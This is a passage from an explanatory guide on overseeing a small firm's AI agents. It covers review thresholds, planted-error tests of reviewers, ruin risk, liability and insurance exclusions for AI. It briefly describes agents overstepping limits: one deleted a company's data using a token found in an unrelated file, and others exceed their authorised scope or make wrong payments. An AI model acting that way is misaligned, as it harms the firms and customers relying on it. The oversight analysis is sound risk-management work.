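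An owner who reviews payments in person doesn't need a bonus for catching mistakes, because the owner bears the loss if a wrong payment gets through. But the owner's attention can still wander, and the owner's time usually costs more than an employee's. At $100 an hour, a 10-minute check costs $16.67, not counting the cost of waiting, which is more than the $13.92 loss it prevents in class C. It makes sense for an employee to do most of the checks and for the owner to review the few payments large enough to threaten the business.

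A firm can also make inspection easier instead of paying more for it. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that makes reviews faster and values people who know which tasks the AI handles badly. For example, an employee who has learned that the agent often misreads handwritten orders can check those and skip the typed ones.

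### Choosing which steps a person should see

Large AI providers already sort actions this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks entirely. Microsoft has argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions. An owner still has to decide which of their own agents' actions need checking.

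Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, offer a cost formula for this. They treat a job such as a purchase as a series of steps, each of which the agent either takes alone or passes to a person. In simplified form:

*expected cost per job = c_A × steps + (c_H − c_A) × steps passed to a person + λ × mistakes in the agent's own steps*

Here *c_A* is the cost of a step the agent takes alone, *c_H* is the cost of a step that goes to a person, and *λ* is the cost of a mistake. Passing one more step to a person adds *c_H − c_A* and removes *λ* multiplied by the chance that the agent gets that step wrong. A person should therefore see a step when:

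*chance of a mistake > (c_H − c_A) ÷ λ*

If the difference in cost is $3 and a mistake costs $500, the threshold is a 0.6% chance of a mistake. This is the same rule as the value of a check, except that it assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, the threshold rises to 1%. The average class B action has a 0.4% chance of a mistake, which is below both thresholds.

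But the mistake rate varies widely within class B. Suppose that refunds to new customers and orders with unusual quantities make up a tenth of the class and account for half of its mistakes. About 2% of those 245 actions are wrong, so checking one prevents an average loss of $6. Each check costs $3, so checking them all gains $735 a year. If the automated checker already stops 83% of the mistakes, each check prevents only about $1 of loss and isn't worth its cost.

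An owner rarely knows the chance of a mistake at each step, so Pal and Bhattacharya use three warning signs from the firm's past records. A step goes to a person if the records contain too few similar cases, if staff took many different next steps in those cases, or if a lot of money is involved. They use entropy to measure how much the next steps varied. It is zero when the next step was always the same, 1 bit when two next steps were equally common, and 2 bits when four were.

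They tried the method on a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. Their simulated agent learned from the first 80% of the cases and always took the next step that had been most common. They then compared its choices with what staff had done in the remaining cases. The three rows differ in how varied the past records could be before the agent had to ask.

| Entropy allowed before the agent asks | Steps per purchase that go to a person | Purchases completed without a mistake |
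|---|---|---|
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |

At $3 per step, moving from the loosest rule to the middle one costs $1.08 per purchase and prevents 4.4 failures in every hundred purchases, so the move is worthwhile if a failed purchase costs more than about $25. Moving from the middle rule to the strictest costs another $2.28 per purchase and prevents six more failures per hundred, which is worthwhile if a failure costs at least $38. An owner can use the same arithmetic to compare any two rules for when the agent must ask.

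The completion rates are a poor guide to how a real agent would perform. The simulated agent only copied the most common past behaviour, and the study counted any departure from what staff did as a mistake, even if the alternative was acceptable. It also counted every step sent to a person as correct, so the strict rule would gain much less with a reviewer who misses 40% of mistakes, or 86% like the testers in Anthropic's study.

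A small firm also has fewer records. Pal and Bhattacharya required 50 similar cases before the agent could act alone. Any kind of task that makes up less than 2% of a year's 2,450 class B actions would not reach 50 cases in that year. A simpler version is to have a person check the first 50 cases of any new kind of task, then stop checking if mistakes are rare and cheap.

Waiting for people's answers may still delay a firm whose agent mostly works alone. In the purchasing records, the agent could take 72% of all steps by itself under the middle rule, but only about half of the purchases were completed without a person. If each of the others waits a day for an answer, the delay may cost more than the reviewer's time. Answering questions in batches twice a day limits both the waiting and the interruptions.

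### Measuring detection with planted errors

Since so much depends on the detection rate, a firm that pays for checks should measure it. The most direct way is to plant errors, even if the firm offers no bonus. Someone other than the reviewer adds known mistakes to the queue, such as a refund outside the policy or an invoice with a changed account number. The detection rate is the share of these mistakes that the reviewer catches.

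When the firm plants a bad action to test the reviewer, it must make sure the action can't take effect if approved, or the test may send money to a stranger. The safest choices are a dummy order or a payment that the system cancels automatically. The agent's own past mistakes make the best test cases because they are realistic. The firm can also run the same cases through the automated checker for a few cents.

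Testing the reviewer with 20 planted errors would cost about $133, at ten minutes each to prepare and review. If the reviewer caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, though the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. That whole range is above the 32% needed to break even on class C. If the reviewer caught only 3, the check would probably be losing money.

Planting errors can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to search for a letter that appeared in one in ten real images. Adding 50 images that contained the letter, and pointing it out after each answer, helped the students find it in more of the real images without raising more false alarms. In an earlier experiment, in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets increased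 false alarms, so a firm that plants errors should count false alarms too.

The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters, the planted images mostly helped them find whichever letter appeared in those images more often. An employee used to spotting planted errors in account numbers may still miss a wrong discount, so the planted errors should cover each kind of mistake the firm fears. A measured detection rate also applies only while the planting continues, since detection may fall again when it stops.

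Airports have used this method for years by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that screeners recognise some of the images as artificial, which could make the method less effective. A reviewer in a small office may likewise recognise planted invoices if they all come from the same colleague's computer.

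A firm could instead use two reviewers. In breast screening, adding known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. But a second reviewer would be too expensive for the example firm. If each reviewer independently caught 60% of class C mistakes, the second would cost $7.50 and prevent another $5.57 of loss, or less if both tended to miss the same things.

Between tests, the approval log can show when a review has become empty. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest several signs:

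- The reviewer spends less time on each action but approves just as many.
- Complicated actions take no longer to review than simple ones.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less often.
- The reviewer stops asking for more information when the stakes are high.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are approving actions without checking them. Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a hint that many were clicking by reflex, but a perfect reviewer of the example firm's class B actions would approve 99.6%. Reviewers may also disagree less often because the agent has improved. Review time is stronger evidence, because nobody can do a 10-minute check of a payment batch in 15 seconds.

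Mitchell and colleagues warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving a request open for ten minutes before approving it. In a firm of 12, the log covers only one or two named colleagues. The owner should tell them about the planted errors in advance and treat a missed one as a reason to change the work, perhaps with shorter sessions, a different reviewer or fewer routine approvals. If detection in class C is still below 32% after that, the firm would do better to drop the check and spend the $375 on testing its backups.

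## Losses the firm could not survive

The example firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $400,000 loss. Suppose a wholesaler worth $72 million uses an agent with the same risk. Both firms have an expected loss of $8,000 a year. The wholesaler would pay for the damage out of its bank balance and keep trading. The example firm has only $120,000 in cash, so it would have to borrow or close. Its owner can reasonably pay more than $8,000 a year to remove the risk, while the wholesaler has little reason to.

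How much more the firm should spend on oversight depends on its cash, its credit and the owner's other wealth. But if the agent harms other people, a limited company can't pay out more than it owns, so its owner may have too little reason to prevent the largest losses.

### Cash reserves and credit

Bank researchers often measure a firm's reserves in cash buffer days, the number of days it could keep making its usual payments if no money came in. In JPMorgan Chase's *Small business snapshot* (2026), which covers 2.1 million American firms, the median in 2025 was 17.6 days. In older figures from the JPMorgan Chase Institute, only 40% of firms had more than three weeks. The example firm pays out $1.85 million a year, or about $5,070 a day, so its cash would last about 24 days. That is somewhat better than the median, but the comparison is loose because the median firm in the 2025 data had revenue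 of only $125,200.

Of the example firm's $400,000 loss, $250,000 would fall due mostly within months, so the firm would need at least $130,000 more than it has. The other $150,000 would come from lost customers over a year and roughly cancel that year's profit. If the owner lives on that profit, the gap is closer to the full $280,000.

Many small firms can't borrow what they need even in an ordinary year. The Federal Reserve Banks found that 42% of applicants got all the financing they sought, 36% got part of it and 22% got none. More than a third of those applicants wanted less than $50,000. A firm that had just lost its records would probably do worse, because its sales would be falling and it couldn't show lenders what it used to sell.

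### Do most small firms close after a cyberattack?

According to a popular statistic, 60% of small businesses close within six months of a cyberattack. If that were true, any serious data loss would probably end the firm.

Nobody has found a study behind the number. People usually credit it to the National Cyber Security Alliance, an American nonprofit, but the alliance says it is a third-party statistic from 2011 whose original source it cannot verify. Sjouwerman (2017), in *How A Fake Cybersecurity Statistic Raced Through Washington*, quotes an investigation by the news site Nextgov, which traced the claim to an infographic that the alliance had since removed. According to MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die*, companies that sell IT services were still putting the number on their websites in 2026.

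The 60% figure is also implausible. SecureWorld's *Survey Reveals the Top Cybersecurity Risks, Challenges for SMBs* reports that 50.5% of small businesses had a confirmed or suspected incident in the past 12 months. If 60% of those firms closed, cyber incidents alone would shut about 30% of all small businesses every year. Many suspected incidents are trivial, so a stricter definition of an attack would give a lower total, but the claim as people usually repeat it can't be right.

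In Fortune (2026), the owner of a 116-year-old business writes that it would have closed forever if a recovery had not come through. The same article cites a commissioned survey in which losses averaged nearly $60,000 for payment fraud and more than $90,000 for email compromise. The example firm could pay either amount from its cash, but not $400,000. An owner will learn more from comparing the worst plausible loss with the firm's own cash and credit than from any national closure rate.

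### Three cases for the example firm

At the start of each case below, the firm has not bought any limits and has a 2% chance of a class C loss each year. Over five years, its chance of at least one such loss is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

Economists describe an owner's aversion to large losses with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. The owner chooses the option with the highest average utility. With logarithmic utility, losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level of wealth. Falling from $720,000 to $360,000 is as bad as falling from $360,000 to $180,000, so each further dollar lost hurts more than the one before.

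Let *W* be the owner's wealth, *L* the loss and *p* its yearly probability. The most the owner should pay to remove the risk is the payment *m* that leaves average utility unchanged:

*ln(W − m) = (1 − p) × ln W + p × ln(W − L)*

*m = W × [1 − (1 − L/W)^p]*

**The owner can borrow, and the loss is $400,000.** The firm's cash and resale value total $720,000, and for simplicity the owner has no other wealth. The loss would leave $320,000, or 44.4% of the total. Raising 0.444 to the power of 0.02 gives 0.984, so the owner should pay up to 1.6% of $720,000, or about $11,600 a year. That is 45% more than the expected loss of $8,000. The same formula gives about $8,020 for the $72 million wholesaler.

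If the owner can borrow, a $650,000 loss would leave them with only $70,000. The expected loss is $13,000, but the formula gives about $32,800, two and a half times as much. For a $50,000 loss, the formula gives $1,040, close to the expected loss of $1,000. For small losses, an owner can therefore use the basic rule and ignore utility.

**If nobody will lend, the firm closes.** The mistake still costs $400,000, but the owner loses the firm's whole value of $720,000, assuming a closed firm has no resale value. The expected loss is 2% of that, or $14,400 a year. Even an owner who doesn't mind risk should count this figure instead of $8,000.

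Logarithmic utility gives no sensible answer in the third case, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. The formula therefore implies that the owner should pay almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin. Few people would, partly because a ruined owner can still earn a wage. If the owner also has $100,000 that creditors can't reach, the formula gives about $33,800.

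In the third case, being able to borrow cuts the owner's expected loss from $14,400 to $8,000, so a dependable line of credit is worth about $6,400 a year to a firm that has no limits in place. The owner has to arrange it while the firm is healthy and check when the bank may withdraw it.

Limits are much better value. The package of backups and narrow credentials costs $2,000, saves $6,840 in expected loss, and is worth about $10,000 a year to the owner in the first case.

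With both the package and the weekly review in place, the chance of the full loss is 0.08% a year, or about 0.4% over five years. Removing the remaining risk of that loss is then worth at most about $470 a year in the first case and $1,340 in the second. In the third case, the expected loss from closure falls to about $580, and the line of credit is worth only about $260 a year.

These small amounts depend on the backup working. If restoration failed half the time instead of one time in ten, the chance of the full loss would be 0.4% a year, five times as high. A poor reviewer would raise the chance less, to about 0.17% at the 13.6% detection rate of the testers in Anthropic's study.

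### Measuring the worst years with CVaR

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a firm considers 100 equally likely versions of next year. In 90 of them it loses nothing, in five it loses $10,000, in three it loses $50,000 and in two it loses $400,000. The expected loss is $10,000. The worst 5% consists of the last five versions, so the CVaR is:

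*(3 × $50,000 + 2 × $400,000) ÷ 5 = $190,000*

A firm that loses exactly $10,000 every year has the same expected loss, but its CVaR is only $10,000. CVaR therefore distinguishes two firms that the basic rule treats as identical, and the owner can compare it with the cash in the bank. A simpler measure, value at risk, gives only the smallest loss in the worst 5% of years. It is zero for the example firm's class C losses, because 98% of years have none, so an owner who relied on it would see no danger.

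CVaR can be misleading too. Before limits, the worst 5% of the example firm's years consist of the 2% with a $400,000 loss and another 3% with no class C loss, so the CVaR is $160,000, or 20 times the expected loss of $8,000. Whenever the total chance of a loss is below 5%, CVaR is just this multiple of the expected loss, and it adds no information about such a loss unless the owner looks at a smaller slice of years. In the worst 1% of years, the average class C loss is $400,000 before limits and about $46,000 after limits and review. In the worst 0.1%, it is still about $324,000 after limits and review, because they make a ruinous year much rarer but hardly reduce the loss when one happens.

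CVaR also doesn't depend on the owner's wealth, so the owner can't use it to decide how much to spend. It is most useful for setting a target, such as keeping the average loss in the worst 1% of years below the $120,000 the firm has in cash.

### The argument from long-run growth

Peters and Adamou (2015), in *Insurance makes wealth grow faster*, reach the same equation as logarithmic utility without assuming any attitude to risk. Without their derivation, the figures from logarithmic utility may look arbitrary, since an owner could have some other attitude to risk.

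In one example, a merchant with $100,000 sends out a ship for a month. If it arrives, the merchant gains $4,000. The ship has a 5% chance of sinking, and replacing it would cost $30,000. An insurer offers to cover the full $34,000 difference for a fee of $1,800. The expected payout is only $1,700, so buying the policy lowers the merchant's average gain from $2,300 to $2,200. By the basic rule, the merchant should refuse.

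Peters and Adamou object to the average itself. It describes what each merchant would get if a large group pooled their results, but a lone merchant has only one ship and one history. Wealth also compounds, so a loss shrinks the sum on which later gains build. A business that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next has lost a quarter of its value, although its average change is zero. Peters and Adamou therefore compare long-run growth rates:

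*growth without insurance = 95% × ln(104,000 ÷ 100,000) + 5% × ln(70,000 ÷ 100,000) = 1.9% a month*

*growth with insurance = ln(102,200 ÷ 100,000) = 2.2% a month*

Paying the fee makes the merchant's wealth grow faster. Accepting it does the same for an insurer with $1 million, because the possible loss is a small part of the insurer's wealth. The same argument applies to a backup, which also removes a large loss for a fixed yearly payment. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou go further and argue that people who maximise expected utility generally fail to maximise the utility they actually get over time.

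Economists reject both the criticism and the proposed replacement. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility ranks uncertain prospects, including ones that somebody faces only once. Like any decision under uncertainty, this involves imagining outcomes that may never happen, but doesn't require anyone to experience the average outcome.

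Doctor and colleagues also give a case where the average growth rate is a bad guide. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 each round, so the person is certain to end up with less than a cent. The second has a 1 in 10,000 chance per round of wiping out practically everything and otherwise multiplies wealth by ten, so more than 99.9% of the time the person ends up with $10 million. If the wipe-out is severe enough, the first process has the higher average growth rate, yet almost everyone would choose the second. Doctor and colleagues add that people care about what they can spend along the way, not only about their final wealth.

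Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a number γ, called relative risk aversion, and the utility function *x^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ)*. In *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, Toda (2023) shows that, in the investment problem he examines, maximising growth gives the same answer as expected utility only when γ is 1, which is logarithmic utility. The economist Paul Samuelson made a related objection decades earlier. According to *A resource theory of gambling* (2025), he accepted that maximising logarithmic utility is consistent but denied that every investor should do it.

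The choice of γ matters most when the loss would take nearly everything. For the example firm, still at a 2% yearly chance:

| Relative risk aversion | Most worth paying to remove a $400,000 loss | Most worth paying to remove a $650,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (expected loss only) | $8,000 | $13,000 |
| 0.5 | $9,600 | $19,700 |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | $11,600 | $32,800 |
| 2 | $17,600 | $112,800 |

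The economists' argument is stronger for a small firm. With a 2% yearly chance of a class C loss, an owner has about a 55% chance of working for 30 years without one, so the long run is longer than most owners' careers. Many owners also spend their profits instead of reinvesting them, so their firms' wealth doesn't compound as the merchant's does. A 60-year-old owner whose pension is the business can sensibly pay more to avoid such a loss than a 30-year-old with a well-paid trade to fall back on. But both sides agree that paying more than the expected loss can be rational, and logarithmic utility is a reasonable middle estimate for an owner with no strong view.

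### When others bear most of the loss

So far the firm has borne its own losses. Suppose instead that the agent sends customers the wrong safety instructions for a product, causing $2,000,000 of harm. If the firm is a limited company and the owner has guaranteed nothing, the owner loses at most the $720,000 in the business, and the victims are not compensated for the other $1,280,000. If the chance of this happening is 2% a year, the owner's expected loss is $14,400 a year, while the expected loss to society as a whole is $40,000.

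*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this gap. A person is judgment-proof if they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Somebody with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. As a result, they may take up activities whose total cost exceeds the benefit, and take too little care in them. A control that costs the example firm $20,000 a year and removes the whole risk would save society twice its price, but an owner who counted only private expected losses would reject it.

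Risk aversion narrows the gap but does not close it. The owner with $100,000 safe from creditors would pay up to $33,800 to avoid losing the business, still less than $40,000. The owner's limit stays the same however much harm the agent could do. If the possible harm were $20 million, society's expected loss would be $400,000 a year, but the owner would still pay no more than $33,800.

Whether a control is worth buying can depend on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care. Suppose a $12,000 control would cut the yearly chance of the $2,000,000 harm from 2% to 0.5%, and a court would regard a firm that bought it as careful. Under strict liability, the control reduces the owner's expected loss by 1.5% of $720,000, or $10,800, which is less than the control costs. Under negligence,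 buying it removes the owner's liability altogether and saves $14,400, which is more than it costs. Shavell finds that, in general, negligence gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive to take care.

That result assumes that care takes effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care when care costs money, as most oversight does. The distinction matters partly because a firm that may go bankrupt pays for its controls in part with money its victims would otherwise have received.

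### Remedies for the gap

**Compulsory liability insurance** makes the firm pay for harm through its premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, describes a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

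Owners whose firms could not survive a large loss rarely buy enough insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $2,000,000 of cover would be $40,000 a year for the example firm, and 64% of it would pay for losses that the owner would otherwise leave to the victims.

Compulsory cover improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and adjust the premium. In Shavell's example, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 and an insured one $500 in premium. If the insurer can't observe care, the premium stays the same and the insured person has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An insurer could easily verify that the example firm has a separate backup, but it would struggle to know whether the bookkeeper really reads the supplier payments. A law requiring full cover could therefore lead the firm to improve its backups but check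 its payments less carefully.

Insurance also has to be available. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) models how the insurance exclusions for generative AI that began in January 2026 affect markets for expert services such as legal work. In the model, the provider's ability to pay was the main constraint on its promises to compensate clients in 3 of 24 combinations of service and country before the exclusions, and in 11 afterwards. Bauer chose the model's inputs instead of estimating them from data, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

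**A minimum level of assets** keeps out the firms with the least to lose, but also some whose activity is worth its risks. A $2,000,000 requirement would stop the example firm from using its agent, even though the $80,000 the agent brings in exceeds the $40,000 of expected harm plus the $18,500 of expected losses in classes A and B. Shavell shows that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

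**Safety rules** can require a firm to take particular precautions, whatever its assets. How well they work depends on how well the regulator chooses them. A firm that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may use an agent for work where the risk outweighs the benefit.

Wider liability makes another party pay when the firm can't. Shavell notes that this reduces risk if that party has assets at stake and some control over the firm's behaviour. A company that supplies agents to thousands of small firms might meet both conditions, since it can build limits into the product.

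### When the owner is personally liable

The $720,000 figure is based on more protection from liability than many owners have. A sole trader is not legally separate from the business, so a victim can claim against the trader's savings and house. Courts can also hold shareholders liable for what their company did, which is called "piercing the corporate veil". In many countries, victims can directly sue a person whose carelessness caused the harm.

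Owners most often take on personal exposure voluntarily, when they borrow. The Federal Reserve Banks found that 59% of small firms with debt had secured it with a personal guarantee, and 38% had pledged the owner's personal assets, up from 31% in 2019. A guarantee gives the lender a claim on the owner, but not the people the agent harms. Closing the firm therefore costs the owner more, but that cost doesn't rise with the harm done to others.

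Guarantees also complicate the first of the three cases, in which the owner borrows to survive. If the owner personally guarantees a $280,000 rescue loan and the firm still fails, the owner loses $1,000,000 instead of $720,000. If the rescue has a 50% chance of working, the owner is equally likely to lose $400,000 or $1,000,000, an average of $700,000. That is barely better than closing at once, and much riskier. An owner should therefore decide before any crisis how much personal wealth to put behind the firm, and count the loss as survivable only if the firm could repay the loan from its normal profits.

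## Insuring against an agent's mistakes

Even with backups, narrow credentials and a weekly review, the example firm has a 0.08% chance each year of losing $400,000. An insurer could take on part of that risk for a yearly premium, but the firm would still have to rebuild any lost records and apologise to its customers. The owner needs to check what the firm's existing policies cover, because most would pay nothing if the firm's own agent deleted its records.

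### How a policy turns a loss into a payment

The **trigger** is the event that must happen before a policy applies, such as a break-in or a lawsuit. The **deductible** is the part of each loss that the firm pays itself. The **limit** is the most the insurer will pay, and a **sublimit** is a lower cap on one kind of cost, such as restoring data. An **exclusion** removes cover for a particular cause or kind of loss, even if the trigger has happened.

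Suppose the example firm buys a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, and the agent then deletes all its records. In the earlier estimate, recovery work cost $72,000, lost sales $48,000, and claims and legal fees $90,000. If the policy covers these costs but not refunds or lost customers, the insurer pays $210,000 − $10,000 = $200,000, which is half the total loss. A $50,000 sublimit on recovery work would reduce the payment to $178,000.

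An insurance payout of half the loss may be enough to save the firm. About $250,000 of the loss would fall due within months. The insurer would pay $200,000, and the firm could cover the other $50,000 from its $120,000 in cash, provided the insurer paid before that cash ran out.

The payment also depends on how the policy counts events. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, notes that thousands of agent actions might count as one event, as several, or as a series with one cause. In the earlier example of a wrong refund rule, the agent made 49 mistakes costing $1,500 each. If the policy covers wrong refunds and treats these as one event, the insurer pays the $73,500 loss minus the $10,000 deductible, or $63,500. If it treats them as 49 events, the insurer pays nothing because each loss is smaller than the deductible. An owner should therefore look for a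 clause that combines losses with the same cause.

### What a small firm's usual policies would pay

A firm can test any policy by asking whether it would pay if the firm's own agent, using a valid login, deleted the firm's data. In that case, nobody has broken in or stolen anything, and no equipment is damaged. The answers below are typical, but coverage depends on each policy's wording.

| Policy | Firm's own deleted data | A customer's claim over the deletion |
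|---|---|---|
| Property | Probably little or nothing | No |
| General liability | No | Rarely |
| Cyber | Only if it covers accidents or system failure as well as attacks | Possibly |
| Errors and omissions | No | Possibly, if the customer alleges carelessness |
| Crime | Probably not | No |
| Directors and officers | No | Rarely |

Many small American firms buy property and general liability cover together. The Insurance Services Office (ISO, 2025), which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, describes its businessowners policy as a package of the two for small and midsize businesses. Property cover usually requires physical damage, so it may not pay when an agent deletes data but leaves the computer intact. However, the law firm Jones Day (2026) suggests that property or cyber cover may pay for lost income when an AI failure interrupts a business.

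General liability insurance pays other people's claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright claims. It doesn't pay for the firm's own losses. Insurers can add cyber liability cover to the businessowners policy, but they must then also add a cyber exclusion, according to *Businessowners Policy Endorsement Changes* from the Big I, an association of American insurance agents. An owner who buys the extra cover should read the two together.

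A cyber policy may not cover a mistake by the firm's own agent. Stewarts explains that typical policies cover unauthorised access, malicious code or an attack that overloads a system. An agent that uses its own login to delete a table has done none of these. Some policies also cover "system failure", but the definition may not include a system that correctly carried out a bad command. The PocketOS case is harder to classify because the agent found a token in an unrelated file. Nobody had given it that token for the task, so a lawyer could argue that its access was unauthorised.

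Cyber insurers have mostly not excluded AI. Big I's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that the broad exclusions are appearing in other policies, including crime and errors-and-omissions policies. The insurer Chubb treats AI as increasing existing risks, so it still counts a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber or privacy incident.

Errors and omissions insurance covers claims that the firm did its work carelessly. This cover would matter most to a firm that holds its clients' records, as PocketOS did. According to Stewarts, a customer will probably need to show more than an agent that "went rogue", such as the firm's failure to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the damage. Policies often exclude intentional acts too. Stewarts argues that an agent's apparently deliberate act should not count as the firm's intention, but the courts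 have not settled the question.

The cheapest way to resolve these doubts is to send the broker a two-sentence description of the deletion and ask for a written answer about each policy. Asking about a payment to the wrong supplier is also worthwhile, because that may fall under a different part of the policy with a different sublimit.

### Exclusions for AI

A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover it anyway. Lawyers call this silent cover, and the law firm Fenwick describes insurers moving away from it, as they did with cyber risk. In January 2026, ISO introduced exclusions for generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* explains that each insurer decides whether to add them to its policies.

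| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage |

ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model fits this definition even if its job is to pay bills. Stewarts warns that broad wording about causes may let an insurer refuse a claim in which AI played any part, even if the policy covers the main cause.

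General liability insurance wouldn't have paid for the deletion even without these exclusions. They matter much more in the earlier example of an agent that sends customers wrong safety instructions and causes $2,000,000 of harm. If customers were hurt, an ordinary general liability policy might pay, up to its limit. It wouldn't pay with CG 40 47 attached, but CG 40 48 would leave the cover for those injuries in place. The businessowners policy uses its own forms, so a firm that has one would need to look for similar wording under a different number.

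Nobody knows how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026), the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin said that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers had started using them. A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the excluded risks. McMullin also expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers may prefer to charge extra for AI risks because a policy with a broad exclusion is harder to sell.

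Some insurers go further with an **absolute exclusion**. Berkley introduced one in 2025 for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", which could include a supplier. Insurance Journal reports that the exclusion also applies to a firm's policies and procedures for AI, so a customer's claim that blames poor oversight rather than the agent may still be excluded.

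This exclusion is probably worse than CG 40 47 for a firm that sells services, because most customer complaints about bad work would fall under errors and omissions insurance. Stewarts advises firms to resist such clauses. A 12-person firm can't negotiate much, but its broker can compare insurers before the policy renews.

### Policies that cover AI by name

Other insurers have begun to sell the cover that these exclusions remove. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* calls this affirmative AI insurance, meaning that the policy says it covers AI. The main products differ in ways that matter to a small firm:

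| Product | Trigger | Firm's own losses | Claims by others | Role of the firm's controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSB | A claim for injury, damage or advertising harm caused by AI | No | Yes | No particular controls advertised |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | Yes | Yes | Insurer assesses monitoring, the agent's authority and governance |
| Armilla | AI errors, harmful output or agent failures | Mainly legal and regulatory costs | Yes | Policy includes independent certification |
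| AIUC | Harm caused by an agent | Depends on the contract | Yes | Audit against the AIUC-1 standard |

HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced its insurance product for small businesses in March 2026. HSB presents it as a response to ISO's exclusions, and it covers almost the same claims that CG 40 47 excludes. HSB's examples are a cleaning robot that hits a customer, a faulty system that sets off a sprinkler over customers' belongings, and an AI-written message that infringes a copyright. The policy would not pay to restore a deleted database.

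An owner can't buy the cover directly from HSB. According to Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*, partner insurers will add it to their own business policies once regulators approve, so the owner has to ask whether the firm's present insurer offers it. HSB's product page gives no limit or price.

**Cowbell** has the closest match to the example firm's problem. Its policy for American businesses that use agents goes on sale on January 1, 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an AI Incident includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output. Manipulation by an outsider also counts. The policy may pay for:

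- investigating and containing the incident
- correcting wrong output and telling the people who received it
- money lost in wrong transactions that the firm can't recover
- AI charges that an agent runs up in a loop, or that a thief runs up with stolen credentials
- legal defence, damages and some fines

One of Cowbell's examples is an agent that misreads approval statuses and pays suppliers twice or pays for cancelled orders. If a supplier then goes into liquidation, the firm may never recover the money. This is the wrong batch payment on the example firm's list, and a backup can't reverse it.

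It is less clear whether the policy would cover the deletion. Insurance Journal mentions deleted records as a danger and says the policy addresses the cost of restoring operations, but its list of covers does not name data restoration or lost sales. Those two items make up $120,000 of the $210,000 that the imagined policy covered, so an owner should ask about both before buying.

The trigger also makes a firm's own rules more valuable. An owner who has written down what the agent may do, and which actions need approval, can show that the agent exceeded its scope, which may be hard to prove if the agent had a general login and no rules.

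Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that Cowbell will assess how a firm monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls govern them. Neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal gives a limit or a price. Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers on a non-admitted basis, meaning the insurer is not licensed in the buyer's state, so the state's guarantee fund usually won't pay claims if the insurer fails. Until now, Cowbell's affirmative AI cover came with a cyber product launched in April for businesses with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion, with limits of up to $10 million (Cowbell, 2026).

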